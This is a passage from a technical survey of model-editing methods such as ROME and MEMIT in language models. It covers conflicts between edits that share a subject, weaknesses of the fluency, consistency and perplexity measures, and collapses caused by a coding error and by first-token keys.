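| GPT-J | MEMIT | 98.7 | 87.1 | 74.1 | 85.4 | 620.7 |
| GPT-J | BLUE | 99.6 | 97.4 | 64.9 | 84.0 | 616.0 |
| GPT-2 XL | MEMIT | 79.6 | 65.9 | 70.0 | 71.4 | 625.7 |
| GPT-2 XL | BLUE | 87.5 | 78.1 | 65.4 | 75.9 | 615.3 |

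BLUE makes the new facts hold more firmly but affects similar subjects more. Lowering $\lambda$ has the same effect, so some of BLUE's advantage may come from stronger edits rather than better targeting. BLUE's gains were larger when Li and colleagues applied batches in sequence.

Editing more layers still improved efficacy, generalisation and specificity in Meng and colleagues' own tests on GPT-J. How to divide the change among the layers is an open question. *From Backward Spreading to Forward Replay* (2026) compares the equal split with assigning each layer the whole remaining distance. In the rough calculation above, the second method would leave less than 2% of the distance uncovered, but the lowest layer would have to supply half of the change. *Hierarchical Orthogonal Residual Spread for Precise Massive Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) objects that the equal split ignores differences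 in importance between layers, and makes the residuals of neighbouring layers orthogonal instead.

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue in *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* that editing only the chosen layers is not enough. They tracked old and new answers through LLaMA-7B and found that, at the end of the prompt, higher layers promote the old answer but not the new one, so their method also edits a group of high layers.

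### Several facts about one subject

MEMIT requires that a batch contain no contradictions, but it checks only for different objects with the same subject and relation. A person's employer and nationality pass this check. Yet both facts have the same key if the name comes first in the prompt, and they need different values. If $u$ facts share the key $k$, the batch formula gives

$$\Delta k = \frac{us}{1+us}\,\bar{r}, \qquad \bar{r} = \frac{1}{u}\sum_{i=1}^{u} r_i$$

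with $s$ defined as before. The layer moves towards the average of the residuals, to which each fact contributes only $1/u$. Exact constraints would have no solution at all.

Dong, Shen and Xia (2025), in *MEMIT-Merge*, measured the effect with 100 facts, such as the name of a doctoral advisor, which were either all about John Smith or each about a different person. Efficacy hardly changed with batch size when the people were different, but for John Smith it dropped sharply at a batch size of two and was below 50% at ten. With all 100 facts in one batch, efficacy for John Smith was 27% on GPT-J and 38% on Llama-3-8B, compared with 100% and 99% for different people. MEMIT's main results on CounterFact don't show this problem because each fact there has its own subject.

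MEMIT-Merge searches for one value that makes all the facts about a subject likely, each after its own prompt. This raised efficacy on the 100 facts to 51% on GPT-J and 71% on Llama-3-8B, but made almost no difference for facts about different people. A single vector can evidently hold several new facts about one person, but not all 100.

The words before a subject's name also affect how much edits conflict. Dong and colleagues found that "The name of the doctoral advisor of John Smith is" causes less conflict than "John Smith's doctoral advisor is", because attention mixes the relation into the key. But this mixing can also create conflicts between different subjects. When prompts begin with "The twin city of", the shared words make the keys so similar that MEMIT's efficacy on Llama-2-7B was close to zero, according to Dai and colleagues. Their method, EAMET, searches for targets that give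 similar residuals to facts with similar keys. After 10,000 CounterFact edits on Llama-2-7B, its efficacy was 89.1%, compared with 25.0% for MEMIT. Part of that gain came from the choice of layers, since EAMET reached only 77.6% when it edited layers 4 to 8. On Llama-3-8B, where MEMIT already worked well, the two methods performed almost equally.

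## How fluency, coherence and general ability are measured

After 10,000 edits with MEMIT, GPT-J had a fluency score of 619.9, almost the same as before. That number shows only that the model's text didn't repeat itself much. Studies of editing often use "fluency" or "damage" loosely for four different properties, each with its own measure:

| Property | Usual measure |
|---|---|
| The text does not repeat itself | Fluency score |
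| The text makes sense and stays on topic | Ratings by readers |
| The text agrees with the new fact | Consistency score |
| The model can still do unrelated tasks | Perplexity, benchmark accuracy |

A model can do well on one of these and badly on the rest.

### The fluency score

To compute the score, researchers let the edited model continue an opening from CounterFact and count how often each sequence of two or three words occurs. Let $f_n(k)$ be the frequency of sequence $k$ as a share of all $n$-word sequences in the text. In the MEMIT paper, Meng and colleagues define the score as

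$$F = \frac{2}{3}H_2 + \frac{4}{3}H_3, \qquad H_n = -\sum_k f_n(k)\log_2 f_n(k)$$

The entropy $H_n$ is zero if the same sequence occurs every time, and $\log_2 m$ if $m$ sequences occur equally often. Three-word sequences count twice as much as two-word ones.

Take a text that consists of one word repeated 100 times. It has only one two-word sequence and one three-word sequence, both with a frequency of 1, and since $\log_2 1 = 0$ the score is zero. Now take 100 different words in random order. They form 99 two-word sequences and 98 three-word sequences, and each occurs once:

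$$F = \frac{2}{3}\log_2 99 + \frac{4}{3}\log_2 98 \approx 4.42 + 8.82 = 13.24$$

No text of 100 words can score higher, so random nonsense gets top marks.

Published scores are around 620, not 13. The weights in the formula add up to 2, whereas Meng and colleagues describe the score in the ROME paper as a weighted average, whose weights would add up to 1. Halving 13.24 and multiplying by 100 gives 662, a little above the highest scores in the published tables, so this is probably the scale they use. On that scale, some simple texts of about 100 words would score as follows:

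| Text | Fluency score |
|---|---|
| One word, repeated | 0 |
| A three-word name, repeated | 158 |
| A sentence of ten different words, repeated | 332 |
| 100 different words in random order | 662 |

GPT-J scored 387.8 after plain fine-tuning, roughly the score it would get by writing one fifteen-word sentence over and over.

The score also depends on length. A text of twelve different words scores 337, almost the same as the looping ten-word sentence, so a low average can come from short texts as well as repetitive ones. The score exists only for CounterFact, because zsRE has no prompts for generating free text.

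### The consistency score

The consistency score compares the vocabulary of the model's text with that of a reference text from Wikipedia. A program turns each text into a vector with one entry per word, which is the word's count reduced according to how common the word is across texts in general (a weighting known as TF-IDF). The score is the cosine similarity of the two vectors:

$$\text{consistency} = 100 \times \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

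The score is 0 if the texts share no words and 100 if they use the same words in the same proportions. In the ROME paper, the reference texts are articles about other subjects for which the new object is true. If an edit places Gazi University's headquarters in Glasgow, for example, the reference texts are about other organisations with headquarters in Glasgow. The MEMIT paper instead describes the reference as an article about the object itself.

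An unedited model already scores well above zero, because articles about similar things share many words. GPT-2 XL scored 31.9 before any edit and only ten points higher, 41.9, after a ROME edit. Text can also raise the score without asserting the new fact, as "Gazi University has never been in Glasgow" would, because it contains the right words.

Word order has no effect on the consistency score. Shuffling the words of a good article about a Glasgow university would leave its consistency unchanged and would probably raise its fluency score, because shuffling breaks up repeated phrases. The shuffled text would be unreadable but would still score well on both of CounterFact's automatic measures of free text.

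### Where the two scores disagree

Models that have been through thousands of edits show that this weakness matters in practice. The first four rows below come from the MEMIT paper, where ROME made its 10,000 edits one after another and the other two methods made theirs together. The rest come from Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, who made 20,877 CounterFact edits one at a time:

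| Model | Editing method | Fluency | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | None | 622.4 | 29.4 |
| GPT-J | ROME | 589.6 | 3.3 |
| GPT-J | Fine-tuning | 293.9 | 15.9 |
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 619.9 | 40.1 |
| GPT-J | None | 622.2 | 29.7 |
| GPT-J | MEMIT, one at a time | 510.0 | 4.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 338.6 | 6.87 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MEMIT, one at a time | 524.6 | 0.78 |
| Llama-3-8B | None | 568.5 | 3.6 |
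| Llama-3-8B | MEMIT, one at a time | 244.2 | 4.9 |

ROME lowered GPT-J's fluency score by 5% and its consistency score by 89%. The edited model's text was still varied, but it shared almost no vocabulary with the articles it should have resembled. Judged by fluency alone, the model would look nearly intact. Fine-tuning halved fluency but reduced consistency less than ROME did.

MEMIT had a more striking effect on Qwen2.5-7B, raising its fluency score by 55% while its consistency fell almost to zero, but the unedited model's scores are suspect. After the same 20,877 edits with AlphaEdit, a variant of MEMIT that restricts each change to directions the old keys hardly use, the model had a fluency of 626.2 and a consistency of 33.5. Adding that many false facts is unlikely to have made it a much better writer. It seems more likely that the unedited model wrote very short texts or got stuck in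 loops, which even an undamaged model can do, especially if the program always picks the most probable next token. Llama-3-8B's consistency score has a similar problem, since it was lower before editing than after MEMIT had made the model badly repetitive. GPT-J had normal scores before editing, so its results are better evidence that fluency scores can stay high in a broken model.

### What readers notice

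Both scores are computed without anyone reading the text, but for the ROME paper, Meng and colleagues also asked 15 unpaid volunteers to compare passages, using 50 invented facts. For each fact, a volunteer saw three passages about the subject, one each from the unedited GPT-2 XL, a copy edited with ROME and a copy edited with capped fine-tuning. The volunteer ranked the passages first by how well they agreed with the fact, then by how natural and correct the language was. Three people ranked each set, which gave 150 rankings on each criterion.

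Readers judging consistency with the new fact were 1.8 times as likely to choose the ROME text as the fine-tuned text. For fluency, they were 1.3 times as likely to choose the fine-tuned text. If these figures are read as odds, readers preferred ROME in about 64% of the comparisons on consistency and 43% on fluency. With 150 independent rankings, the consistency result would be very unlikely to arise by chance. The loss of fluency is plausible but not firmly established, because a gap of that size would turn up in about one in nine studies even if there were no real difference.

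Fluency is hard to judge in some of the published samples. After an edit that made the footballer Ivan Gudelj an outfielder, the ROME passage included the clause "The outfielder was the outfielder who signed with the Marlins". The three readers still each chose a different passage about Gudelj as the most fluent. When the edit turned the hockey player Marián Hossa into a baseball player, all three readers ranked the ROME text first on both counts.

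Rosati, Gonzales and colleagues (2024), in *Long-form evaluation of model editing*, looked at longer passages and asked more specific questions. They had each model write two articles, one about the edited subject and one about something closely connected to it. If the edit moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, for instance, the second article is about the Champ de Mars, the park where it stands. Readers then rated the articles from 1 to 7 for:

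- edit consistency, or whether the article treats the new fact as true;
- factual consistency, or whether other facts about the subject are still right;
- internal consistency, or whether the articles contradict themselves or each other;
- topicality, or whether the article stays on its subject;
- naturalness, or how fluent the language is.

Graduate students in computer science rated 72 passages, a third from the unedited Llama-2-7B-chat, a third from copies edited with ROME and a third by human writers. The ROME passages scored worse than the unedited model's on almost every measure except edit consistency and topicality. But the students often disagreed, with agreement of 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement in a first round with other raters was no higher than 0.3.

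To cover more edits, Rosati and colleagues had GPT-4 produce 7,164 ratings of other passages, trained a smaller model on those ratings, and checked it against the students' answers. Its average ratings for a further 300 edits, each to a fresh model, were:

| Model | Editing method | Edit consistency | Factual consistency | Topicality | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | None | 1.3 | 2.3 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
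| GPT-J | Capped fine-tuning | 1.5 | 2.1 | 5.6 | 5.4 |
| GPT-J | ROME | 2.8 | 1.5 | 4.1 | 4.4 |
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 2.1 | 2.0 | 5.5 | 5.3 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | None | 2.2 | 3.5 | 7.0 | 6.9 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | Capped fine-tuning | 5.1 | 2.1 | 5.1 | 5.8 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | ROME | 5.4 | 1.9 | 6.5 | 6.2 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | MEMIT | 5.4 | 2.0 | 6.3 | 6.2 |

The two consistency columns are for the article about the edited subject. On GPT-J, a single ROME edit lowered naturalness by a full point and topicality by more than a point. In the ROME paper, such an edit lowered the same model's fluency score by only 0.3%. The texts were different, and the ratings partly reflect how GPT-4 judges writing, but the contrast is large.

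The drop in factual consistency is harder to interpret, because the edit requires some of it. For example, a tower that has been moved to Rome is no longer in France. Rosati and colleagues accept this, but they also found changes that no edit called for. Moving the actress Jeanne Moreau's birthplace to Poland also made her teacher, Denis d'Inès, Polish. Moving the band Barren Earth to Sydney changed its members and its style of music.

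They also read 200 of the worst passages. Some had familiar faults such as repetition, but many had faults that a count of repeated sequences would miss:

- Spaces between words disappeared, which was fairly common with ROME and MEMIT.
- A name changed as the article went on, from Delon to Deloy to Deloyg.
- An article about Milan, which the edit had moved to Japan, gradually turned into one about Tokyo.
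- The iPod was a Nintendo product in one sentence and an Apple product in the next.
- The writer Paul Guimard became a Russian cosplayer born in the 1980s.

These are the lowest-rated passages for each method, so they give no idea of how common such errors are.

The standard scores are poor predictors of these ratings. Efficacy, generalisation and the other short tests correlated at only 0.10 to 0.17 with edit consistency, and between −0.08 and 0.05 with factual and internal consistency. Rosati and colleagues also found that Meng and colleagues' fluency and consistency scores generally correlated poorly with human ratings. The human raters agreed too little with each other for any score to match their ratings closely, but the short tests did almost as badly against the automatic ratings, where disagreement between raters can't explain the result.

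### Tests that cut the answer short

Tests of whether an edit worked usually end before any of these faults can appear. Testers usually supply the correct answer along with the question, a procedure known as teacher forcing, and score only as many tokens as that answer contains. Liu and colleagues explain that the model then predicts all the answer tokens in a single pass.

In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang and colleagues measured separately how much each shortcut inflates the results. They edited Llama-3-8B to correct its answers to 3,000 questions from ordinary question-answering datasets. When they let the model build on its own output but still cut it off at the length of the correct answer, the share of correct tokens fell only slightly, from 98.5% to 96.7% for ROME and from 96.5% to 92.9% for MEMIT.

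Removing the cut-off made a much larger difference. The model now wrote until it produced a full stop, a line break or the marker that ends a text, and another model, GPT-4o-mini, judged whether the answer was correct:

| Prompt | Method | Cut at answer length | Natural stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 20.2 |
| Question only | ROME | 95.4 | 47.8 |
| Question only | MEMIT | 88.6 | 46.1 |
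| With instructions | Fine-tuning | 75.1 | 52.8 |
| With instructions | ROME | 78.3 | 55.6 |
| With instructions | MEMIT | 70.4 | 52.9 |

The figures are percentages of answers judged correct. One edited model, when asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, answered "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and then kept repeating the name. Another, when asked about April Fools' Day, answered April 1st and added that the day ends at noon on April 2nd.

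Some of this loss is probably not damage from editing. The base version of Llama-3-8B isn't specifically trained to answer a question and then stop, so it may run on after a question given without instructions, even if it hasn't been edited. The loss was smaller when instructions came before the question, but it was still 17 to 23 points. The experiment can't fully separate this tendency from editing damage, because it used only questions that the unedited model got wrong.

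Some newer work, such as *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026), makes free generation a core measure, because methods that change the weights aggressively can pass the older tests but do badly when the model writes freely.

### Perplexity and benchmark accuracy

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text that people wrote. For a text of $N$ tokens it is

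$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln P(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})\right)$$

A perplexity of 68 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 68 equally likely tokens. Perplexity is measured on fixed text, so a model can't get a good score by writing varied nonsense.

Benchmarks test more specific abilities. In PIQA, the model chooses which of two ways of doing an everyday task would work. In HellaSwag, it chooses the most sensible of four endings to a passage, and in LAMBADA, it predicts a passage's last word. Scores are meaningful only when compared with guessing, which gets 50% on PIQA, 25% on HellaSwag and about zero on LAMBADA. PIQA and HellaSwag also don't test the model's writing, since it only chooses among given options. The choice of metric can hide damage too. Liu, Zhu and colleagues score a grammar test by F1, which combines precision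 and recall, on the label "acceptable". If most of the sentences were acceptable, a model that labelled all of them acceptable would score well.

Running several benchmarks after every edit would take too long, so Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, tested whether perplexity could stand in for them. They used various editing methods to produce 23 damaged versions each of GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama-2-7B. For each model, twenty versions had perplexities spread between the original value and 1,000, and the other three had perplexities of around 5,000, 10,000 and 50,000. They measured perplexity on 1,000 sentences from books, Wikipedia and the web. Higher perplexity went with lower scores on every task, and all the rank correlations were statistically significant. The relationship was weaker on two question-answering tasks, where scores soon fell to the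 level of guessing as perplexity rose.

They also compared perplexity with the older measures on two edited copies of GPT-2 XL. One edit changed the maker of the software Motion from Apple to Microsoft, and the other moved Vanderbilt University from Nashville to Toronto:

| Measure | Motion | Vanderbilt |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated answer unchanged | Yes | No |
| Fluency | 612.3 | 642.7 |
| Consistency | 69.1 | 43.7 |
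| Perplexity | 6,274.7 | 68.4 |
| PIQA accuracy (%) | 54.6 | 70.8 |

The unedited model has a perplexity of 68.4 and a PIQA accuracy of 70.8%, so the Vanderbilt edit did no visible harm, while the Motion edit left the model close to guessing on PIQA. Yet the model with the Motion edit passed the check on an unrelated question, and it had a higher consistency score than the model with the Vanderbilt edit and only a slightly lower fluency score. In the GPT-J results above, a drop in consistency revealed damage that the fluency score did not, but neither score revealed the damage from the Motion edit.

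Perplexity depends on the sample of text, so values from different studies aren't comparable. The unedited GPT-2 XL, for example, scored 68.4 here but 17.8 in *One Mask to Rule Them All*. A sample of general text is also unlikely to mention the edited subject, so perplexity measured on it probably won't reveal an edit that ruined only what the model writes about that subject.

Perplexity also tracks benchmark scores too loosely to detect moderate damage. Yang and colleagues treat a perplexity above 1,000 as a sign of collapse. One of their Llama-2-7B models, edited repeatedly with MEMIT, reached only 99.8, up from 37.3 before editing, but its accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that people had typed into Google, fell from 18.6% to 1.2%. Its accuracy on PIQA fell less, from 78.5% to 70.7%. They recommend perplexity only for noticing drastic changes, and the evidence supports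 that use better than it supports finer comparisons.

Drastic changes are also easy to miss because researchers report the usual scores as averages. When they edit thousands of separate copies of a model and a few collapse, the average fluency score hardly changes.

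## Sudden collapse after a single edit

With the original ROME code, fewer than one CounterFact edit in 250 ruins GPT-2 XL or GPT-J. The model then writes nonsense on every subject, does no better than guessing on language tasks and can't take further edits. After one such edit, GPT-J completed a sentence about the network that aired Jay Leno's *Tonight Show* with "CBS CBS. CBS CBS. CBS CBS CBS" and went on in the same way. Other output mixes different words, such as "the is, and Syrian aid, and aid" in response to a prompt about tourist attractions in Toronto's twin city.

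Most of the damage comes from a mistake in the code. But the mistake is harmful only because, contrary to Premise 3, a subject's key can change completely when no words come before it.

### How researchers found these edits

The two samples come from *Model Editing at Scale*, in which Gupta and colleagues applied four random sets of 1,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, one edit after another. Nearly every ROME edit succeeded until some point between about the 100th and the 1,000th. Then a single edit erased almost all the earlier ones, and the model's scores on four language tasks dropped to zero.

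Gupta and colleagues tested whether the damage had built up over the whole series by making the fatal edit first, on a fresh model. It did just as much harm. They called such edits disabling edits. On average, these moved the matrix about 400 times as far from its original weights as normal edits did. ROME still writes the new fact in these cases, so an efficacy score doesn't reveal the damage.

In *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, Yang and colleagues searched for such edits systematically. They wrote each of CounterFact's 21,919 facts into its own fresh copy of a model, measured the copy's perplexity on 50 sentences, and counted anything above 1,000 as a collapse. The full set of experiments, with four editing methods, three models and two datasets, took about 43 days of computing on one graphics card. ROME caused collapses in all three models. The last three columns describe the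 copy with the highest perplexity, with accuracy in per cent before and after the edit:

| Model | Collapses | Share of edits | Highest perplexity | PIQA | LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 77 | 0.35% | 179,838 | 70.8 → 52.7 | 44.6 → 0.0 |
| GPT-J | 85 | 0.39% | 184,391 | 75.4 → 51.9 | 61.4 → 0.0 |
| Llama-2-7B | 21 | 0.10% | 7,751 | 78.5 → 50.9 | 68.1 → 0.1 |

These rates fit the earlier experiment. If 0.39% of facts disable the model when edited, half of all random series of edits will include such a fact within about 180 edits, and only 2% will reach 1,000 edits without one. At these rates, Meng and colleagues' 7,500 single edits to GPT-2 XL should have included about 26 collapses, which would lower the average fluency score by two points at most.

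### The hard test sets

Yang and colleagues collected the 107 facts whose edits had made at least one model collapse into a test set called HardCF. In GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, the subject of most of these facts is a single common word at the start of the prompt, such as "France", "Minecraft" or "Xbox". They then had GPT-3.5 write 1,392 more false facts of this kind, for example that France is famous for the Pyramids. They kept the 469 that made GPT-2 XL collapse after a ROME edit and called this set HardEdit.

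A third of the facts written to this pattern therefore caused a collapse when edited in, compared with one in 285 in CounterFact. Collapses are rare in CounterFact partly because few of its prompts begin with a one-word name. Someone updating facts about countries and companies could see collapses far more often.

With ROME, a series of hard edits does much more harm than a series of ordinary ones. After 107 ordinary edits, Llama-2-7B had a perplexity of 37.5, almost the same as before. After the 107 edits in HardCF, its perplexity was about 119 billion. Fine-tuning and MEND did badly on both kinds of edit, so HardCF isn't a specific test of their weaknesses.

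### Two keys in one formula

Gupta and colleagues at first thought disabling edits were a fundamental limitation of ROME. Two of them revised that view in *Rebuilding ROME*, which reports finding nothing in ROME's objective that would make some updates so large. The paper traces the cause to a mistake in the code, which Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) found independently in *The Fall of ROME*.

ROME's formula should use the key $k_*$, averaged over several openings, in every position. In some positions, the released code instead uses the key from the edit prompt with nothing before it. Call this the bare key, $k_b$. The code then computes

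$$\Delta_{\text{code}} = \frac{(v_* - Wk_b)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^T}{k_*^T C^{-1} k_b}$$

In the correct formula, the denominator is $k_*^T C^{-1} k_*$, which is always positive because the same vector appears on both sides of $C^{-1}$. With two different vectors, the denominator can be negative or very close to zero.

Multiplying $\Delta_{\text{code}}$ by the bare key gives exactly $v_* - Wk_b$, so the model returns the new value for the edit prompt and passes the test of efficacy. Every other key $k$ receives the share

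$$\alpha_{\text{code}}(k) = \frac{k^T C^{-1} k_*}{k_b^T C^{-1} k_*}$$

If the denominator is 240 times smaller than usual, these shares are 240 times larger. A key that would normally receive 1% of the edit receives 2.4 times the whole edit. The layer then adds large multiples of the same vector at tokens throughout the text, which probably explains why broken models often repeat a word.

In the store with two landmarks, $k_* = (1, 0)$ and $C^{-1}k_* = (1, -0.75)$, a direction that leaves the output for the Eiffel Tower's key, $(0.6, 0.8)$, unchanged. Suppose the Space Needle's bare key is $(0.61, 0.8)$. The denominator is then $0.61 - 0.75 \times 0.8 = 0.01$. The code has to multiply the edit by 100 for it to take full effect on the bare key, because that key is so close to one the edit was designed to leave unchanged. When other words come before "Space Needle", the store's output therefore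 changes by 100 times the intended amount. The output for a third landmark with the key $(0, 1)$ changes by 75 times that amount in the opposite direction.

Yang and colleagues compared the facts that caused collapse with 1,000 normal ones. These are the average sizes of the numerator and the denominator:

| Model | Numerator, normal | Numerator, collapse | Denominator, normal | Denominator, collapse |
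|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 79.91 | 168.55 | 9.60 | 0.04 |
| GPT-J | 88.69 | 140.27 | 12.78 | 0.04 |
| Llama-2-7B | 16.52 | 4.57 | 2.63 | 0.01 |

The numerator varies by a factor of four at most, while the denominator shrinks by a factor of 240 or more. Dividing the average numerator by the average denominator suggests that a disabling update to GPT-2 XL is about 500 times as large as a normal one, close to the 400-fold difference that Gupta and colleagues measured. An editor can calculate the denominator before changing any weights, so these edits would be easy to reject.

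MEMIT doesn't have this weakness, because for one fact its formula divides by $1 + s$, where $s$ is positive, so the denominator can't be zero. This may be why a fact that disabled GPT-J late in a series of MEMIT edits didn't disable it when Gupta and colleagues edited that fact first. They guessed instead that MEMIT is safer because it spreads an edit over several layers. But the hard facts also cause some other problem, since applying all of HardCF one edit at a time with MEMIT raised Llama-2-7B's perplexity to about 68,500, compared with 99.8 after the same number of ordinary edits.

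### Why the first token is different

The code mixes the two keys in every edit, but this usually does no harm. When a single-token subject opens the prompt, as in almost every disabling edit to GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, the bare key is the key of the text's first token, which has no earlier tokens to attend to. Adding any text before the prompt moves the subject to a later position and gives it an ordinary key. A longer name such as "Space Needle" is safe because the editor takes the key from the name's last token, which is never the first in the text. Questions in zsRE tend to begin with a word like "What" or "Who" rather than the subject, which would explain why ROME edits from that dataset caused no collapse in GPT-J.

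Yang and colleagues tested this explanation and found that the first tokens of normal prompts had the same unusual keys as the subjects of disabling edits. When they put random text before the disabling prompts, the subjects' keys became normal.

*KnowledgeDebugger* repeats the experiment on GPT-2 XL with three new facts. An edit that placed China in Antarctica, with "China" as the first token of the prompt, raised perplexity 50-fold. The other two edits did no damage. One was about Sri Lanka, whose name came at the start of the prompt but is more than one token long, and the other was about Germany, whose name came in the middle of the prompt.

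The keys of first tokens are unusual and nearly identical. At layer 17 of GPT-2 XL, they lie an average of 0.58 from their common centre, compared with 13.9 for the keys of later tokens. The difference appears after layer 8. The similarity of first-token keys probably helps make the denominator so small. Every sampled passage has a first token, so nearly the same key enters the covariance $C$ many times, and ROME then steers its edits away from that direction.

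The reason first tokens have such keys is less clear. Yang and colleagues suspect it is because a first token can attend only to itself. They found no such difference between first and later tokens in the encoder of T5-3B, where attention runs in both directions. Position also matters in some models. When they gave the first token in GPT-2 XL the position signal of the second, the average perplexity after edits that disable the model fell from 19,878 to 1,398. The same change made no useful difference in GPT-J or Llama-2-7B.

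*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a related effect in which a few entries of the hidden state, at a few tokens, are thousands of times larger than the median and nearly constant whatever the text is about. In GPT-2 this happens only at the first token. Models depend on these entries as a kind of fixed offset. Setting four of them to zero in Llama-2-7B cut its average accuracy on five benchmarks from 69.0% to 36.8%.

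The problem with one-word subjects does not occur in Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B because the subject is never the first token. Their tokenisers, the programs that split text into tokens, put a special token at the start of every text. When Yang and colleagues removed this token, edits that had broken GPT-2 XL and GPT-J also broke these models. In Llama-2-7B, the average perplexity rose to 67,437.

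### What the repairs fix

The obvious repair is to use the averaged key everywhere, as the ROME paper intended. Gupta and colleagues call the corrected method r-ROME, and Yang and colleagues call it C-ROME, for Consistent-ROME. On the facts that had caused collapse, it had these effects:

| Model | Perplexity, no edit | Perplexity, ROME | Perplexity, C-ROME | C-ROME efficacy (%) | Efficacy with a prefix (%) |
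|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 68.8 | 26,084.7 | 70.7 | 5.2 | 100 |
| GPT-J | 49.0 | 25,909.2 | 51.8 | 30.6 | 100 |
| Llama-2-7B | 33.2 | 10,574.8 | 33.2 | 18.7 | 12.7 |

The repair prevents the collapse whether the perplexities are maxima or averages. Yang and colleagues label them as maxima, but the figures for ROME are probably closer to averages, because the same paper reports a maximum of 179,186 for GPT-2 XL.

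However, C-ROME usually fails to insert the fact. It writes the new value for the averaged key, but the test prompt begins with the subject and so produces the first-token key, which the edit hardly affects. Putting random text before the prompt at test time raised efficacy to 100% in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. Results on rephrased prompts were still worse than usual, with a generalisation score of 16.9% in GPT-2 XL, compared with 41.9% for normal facts.

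A coding error therefore caused the enormous update, but the method itself causes the failure to insert the fact. In GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, Premise 3 is false when the subject is the first token. The subject then has two different keys, and a single edit can't work for both. Using the bare key everywhere, a variant that Gupta and colleagues call p-ROME, doesn't solve this, because first tokens have such similar keys that an edit about France would probably also affect texts that begin with "Canada".

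For most other subjects, the premise is close enough to true for single edits to work. In 5,000 single edits to GPT-2 XL, the overall score was 89.4 with the original code and 89.2 with r-ROME. On GPT-J, r-ROME raised the score from 89.3 to 92.2, mostly through better specificity. Part of that gain may be an error, because the specificity reported for the original code on GPT-J, 75.8%, is the same as the figure for GPT-2 XL and three points below what Meng and colleagues found.

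The repair matters much more when all the edits go into one model. After 5,000 sequential edits to GPT-J, the overall score was 57.5 with the original code, 75.6 with p-ROME and 80.2 with r-ROME. The updates to the matrix were orders of magnitude smaller with r-ROME and grew smoothly, but the model still got worse as the edits accumulated.

### Subjects that end in a full stop

The 21 edits that break Llama-2-7B, by contrast, usually have subjects that end in a full stop, such as "Call Cobbs, Jr." or "Bandai Co., Ltd.", and they collapse the model even with its special start token in place. The denominator is again close to zero, so the bare key and the averaged key must differ greatly, but Yang and colleagues could not explain why.

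Research on massive activations suggests an answer, although it isn't about editing. In Llama-2-7B, Sun and colleagues found the huge entries at the first token of a text and at the first full stop or line break. *House of Cards* (2024) reports that the first full stop keeps them even when a start token precedes the text. In an edit prompt about Call Cobbs, Jr., the full stop after "Jr" is the first one, and ROME reads the key there. But the random openings used for the averaged key are short sentences with their own full stops, such as "Today is a sunny day." After one of those, the full stop in "Jr." is no longer the first, so it should have an ordinary key.

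If this explanation is right, placing text that contains a full stop before the prompt at test time should make C-ROME's edits work. Yet efficacy with random text was only 12.7%, possibly because that text contained no full stops. A better test would be to make the same 21 edits to Llama-2-13B, where Sun and colleagues found the huge entries only at the first token. If the first full stop is the cause, none of those edits should break the larger model.

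## Gradual decline over a series of edits

Correcting ROME's code stops a single edit from ruining the model, but a long series of edits still damages it gradually. MEMIT never had the coding error, but models edited with it also decline. How soon this happens depends heavily on the model, the facts being edited and the number of edits in each update, so a claim that MEMIT lasts for 1,500 edits means little unless it specifies all three.

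### New edits succeed while older facts decay

In *Model Editing at Scale*, Gupta and colleagues made CounterFact edits to GPT-2 XL and GPT-J one at a time. They checked whether each new edit worked, tested neighbouring facts, counted how many earlier edits the model had lost, and ran four language tasks about every ten edits.

With ROME, nearly every new edit succeeded until the abrupt collapse. But as the edits accumulated, specificity fell steadily, and the model lost a slowly growing share of the facts edited in earlier. Each edit in a series was about a different subject, so edits about other subjects must have damaged the lost facts. Testing each edit only right after making it would have missed this loss, so later studies usually retest all the edits at the end of the series.

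MEMIT's new edits failed more often than ROME's, but the model lost only about a third as many earlier edits. The abrupt phase also came later, after about 1,400 edits in GPT-J and 4,000 in GPT-2 XL, compared with 100 to 1,000 for ROME.

All the ROME results in this study, like those in the MEMIT paper, come from the original code. The coding error therefore mostly explains the abrupt end of each ROME series. The slow decline beforehand is better evidence about the method, though the error probably made it steeper, since the corrected code produces much smaller updates.

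The four tasks were yes-or-no questions about a sentence or a pair of sentences, such as whether a film review is positive or whether two sentences mean the same thing. GPT-J's scores stayed steady under MEMIT until the collapse. GPT-2 XL declined gradually and lost the ability to recognise paraphrases long before it collapsed. Guessing would give an F1 score of about 50% on these tasks, so a model that scored zero after a collapse must have been answering "no" every time or no longer answering.

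None of this tests the model's writing. Gupta and colleagues print some generated text, but only from after the collapse. One sample is less repetitive than the same model's loops of "CBS". Asked to complete a sentence about the language people use in Kentucky, GPT-J wrote "Finnish" several times, then wrote that Finland's broadcaster "has been using Finnish as an official language for decades now".

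### Tasks that require writing

Gu, Xu and colleagues used a wider set of eight tasks in *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024), including some that require the model to write, such as solving mathematical word problems, answering factual questions and summarising conversations. They edited GPT-2 XL, LLaMA-1-7B and LLaMA-2-7B with facts from zsRE. When they applied ROME one edit at a time, scores fluctuated a lot but trended downwards. The method that edits individual neurons did far worse, and a single edit left LLaMA-1-7B with scores close to zero on all eight tasks.

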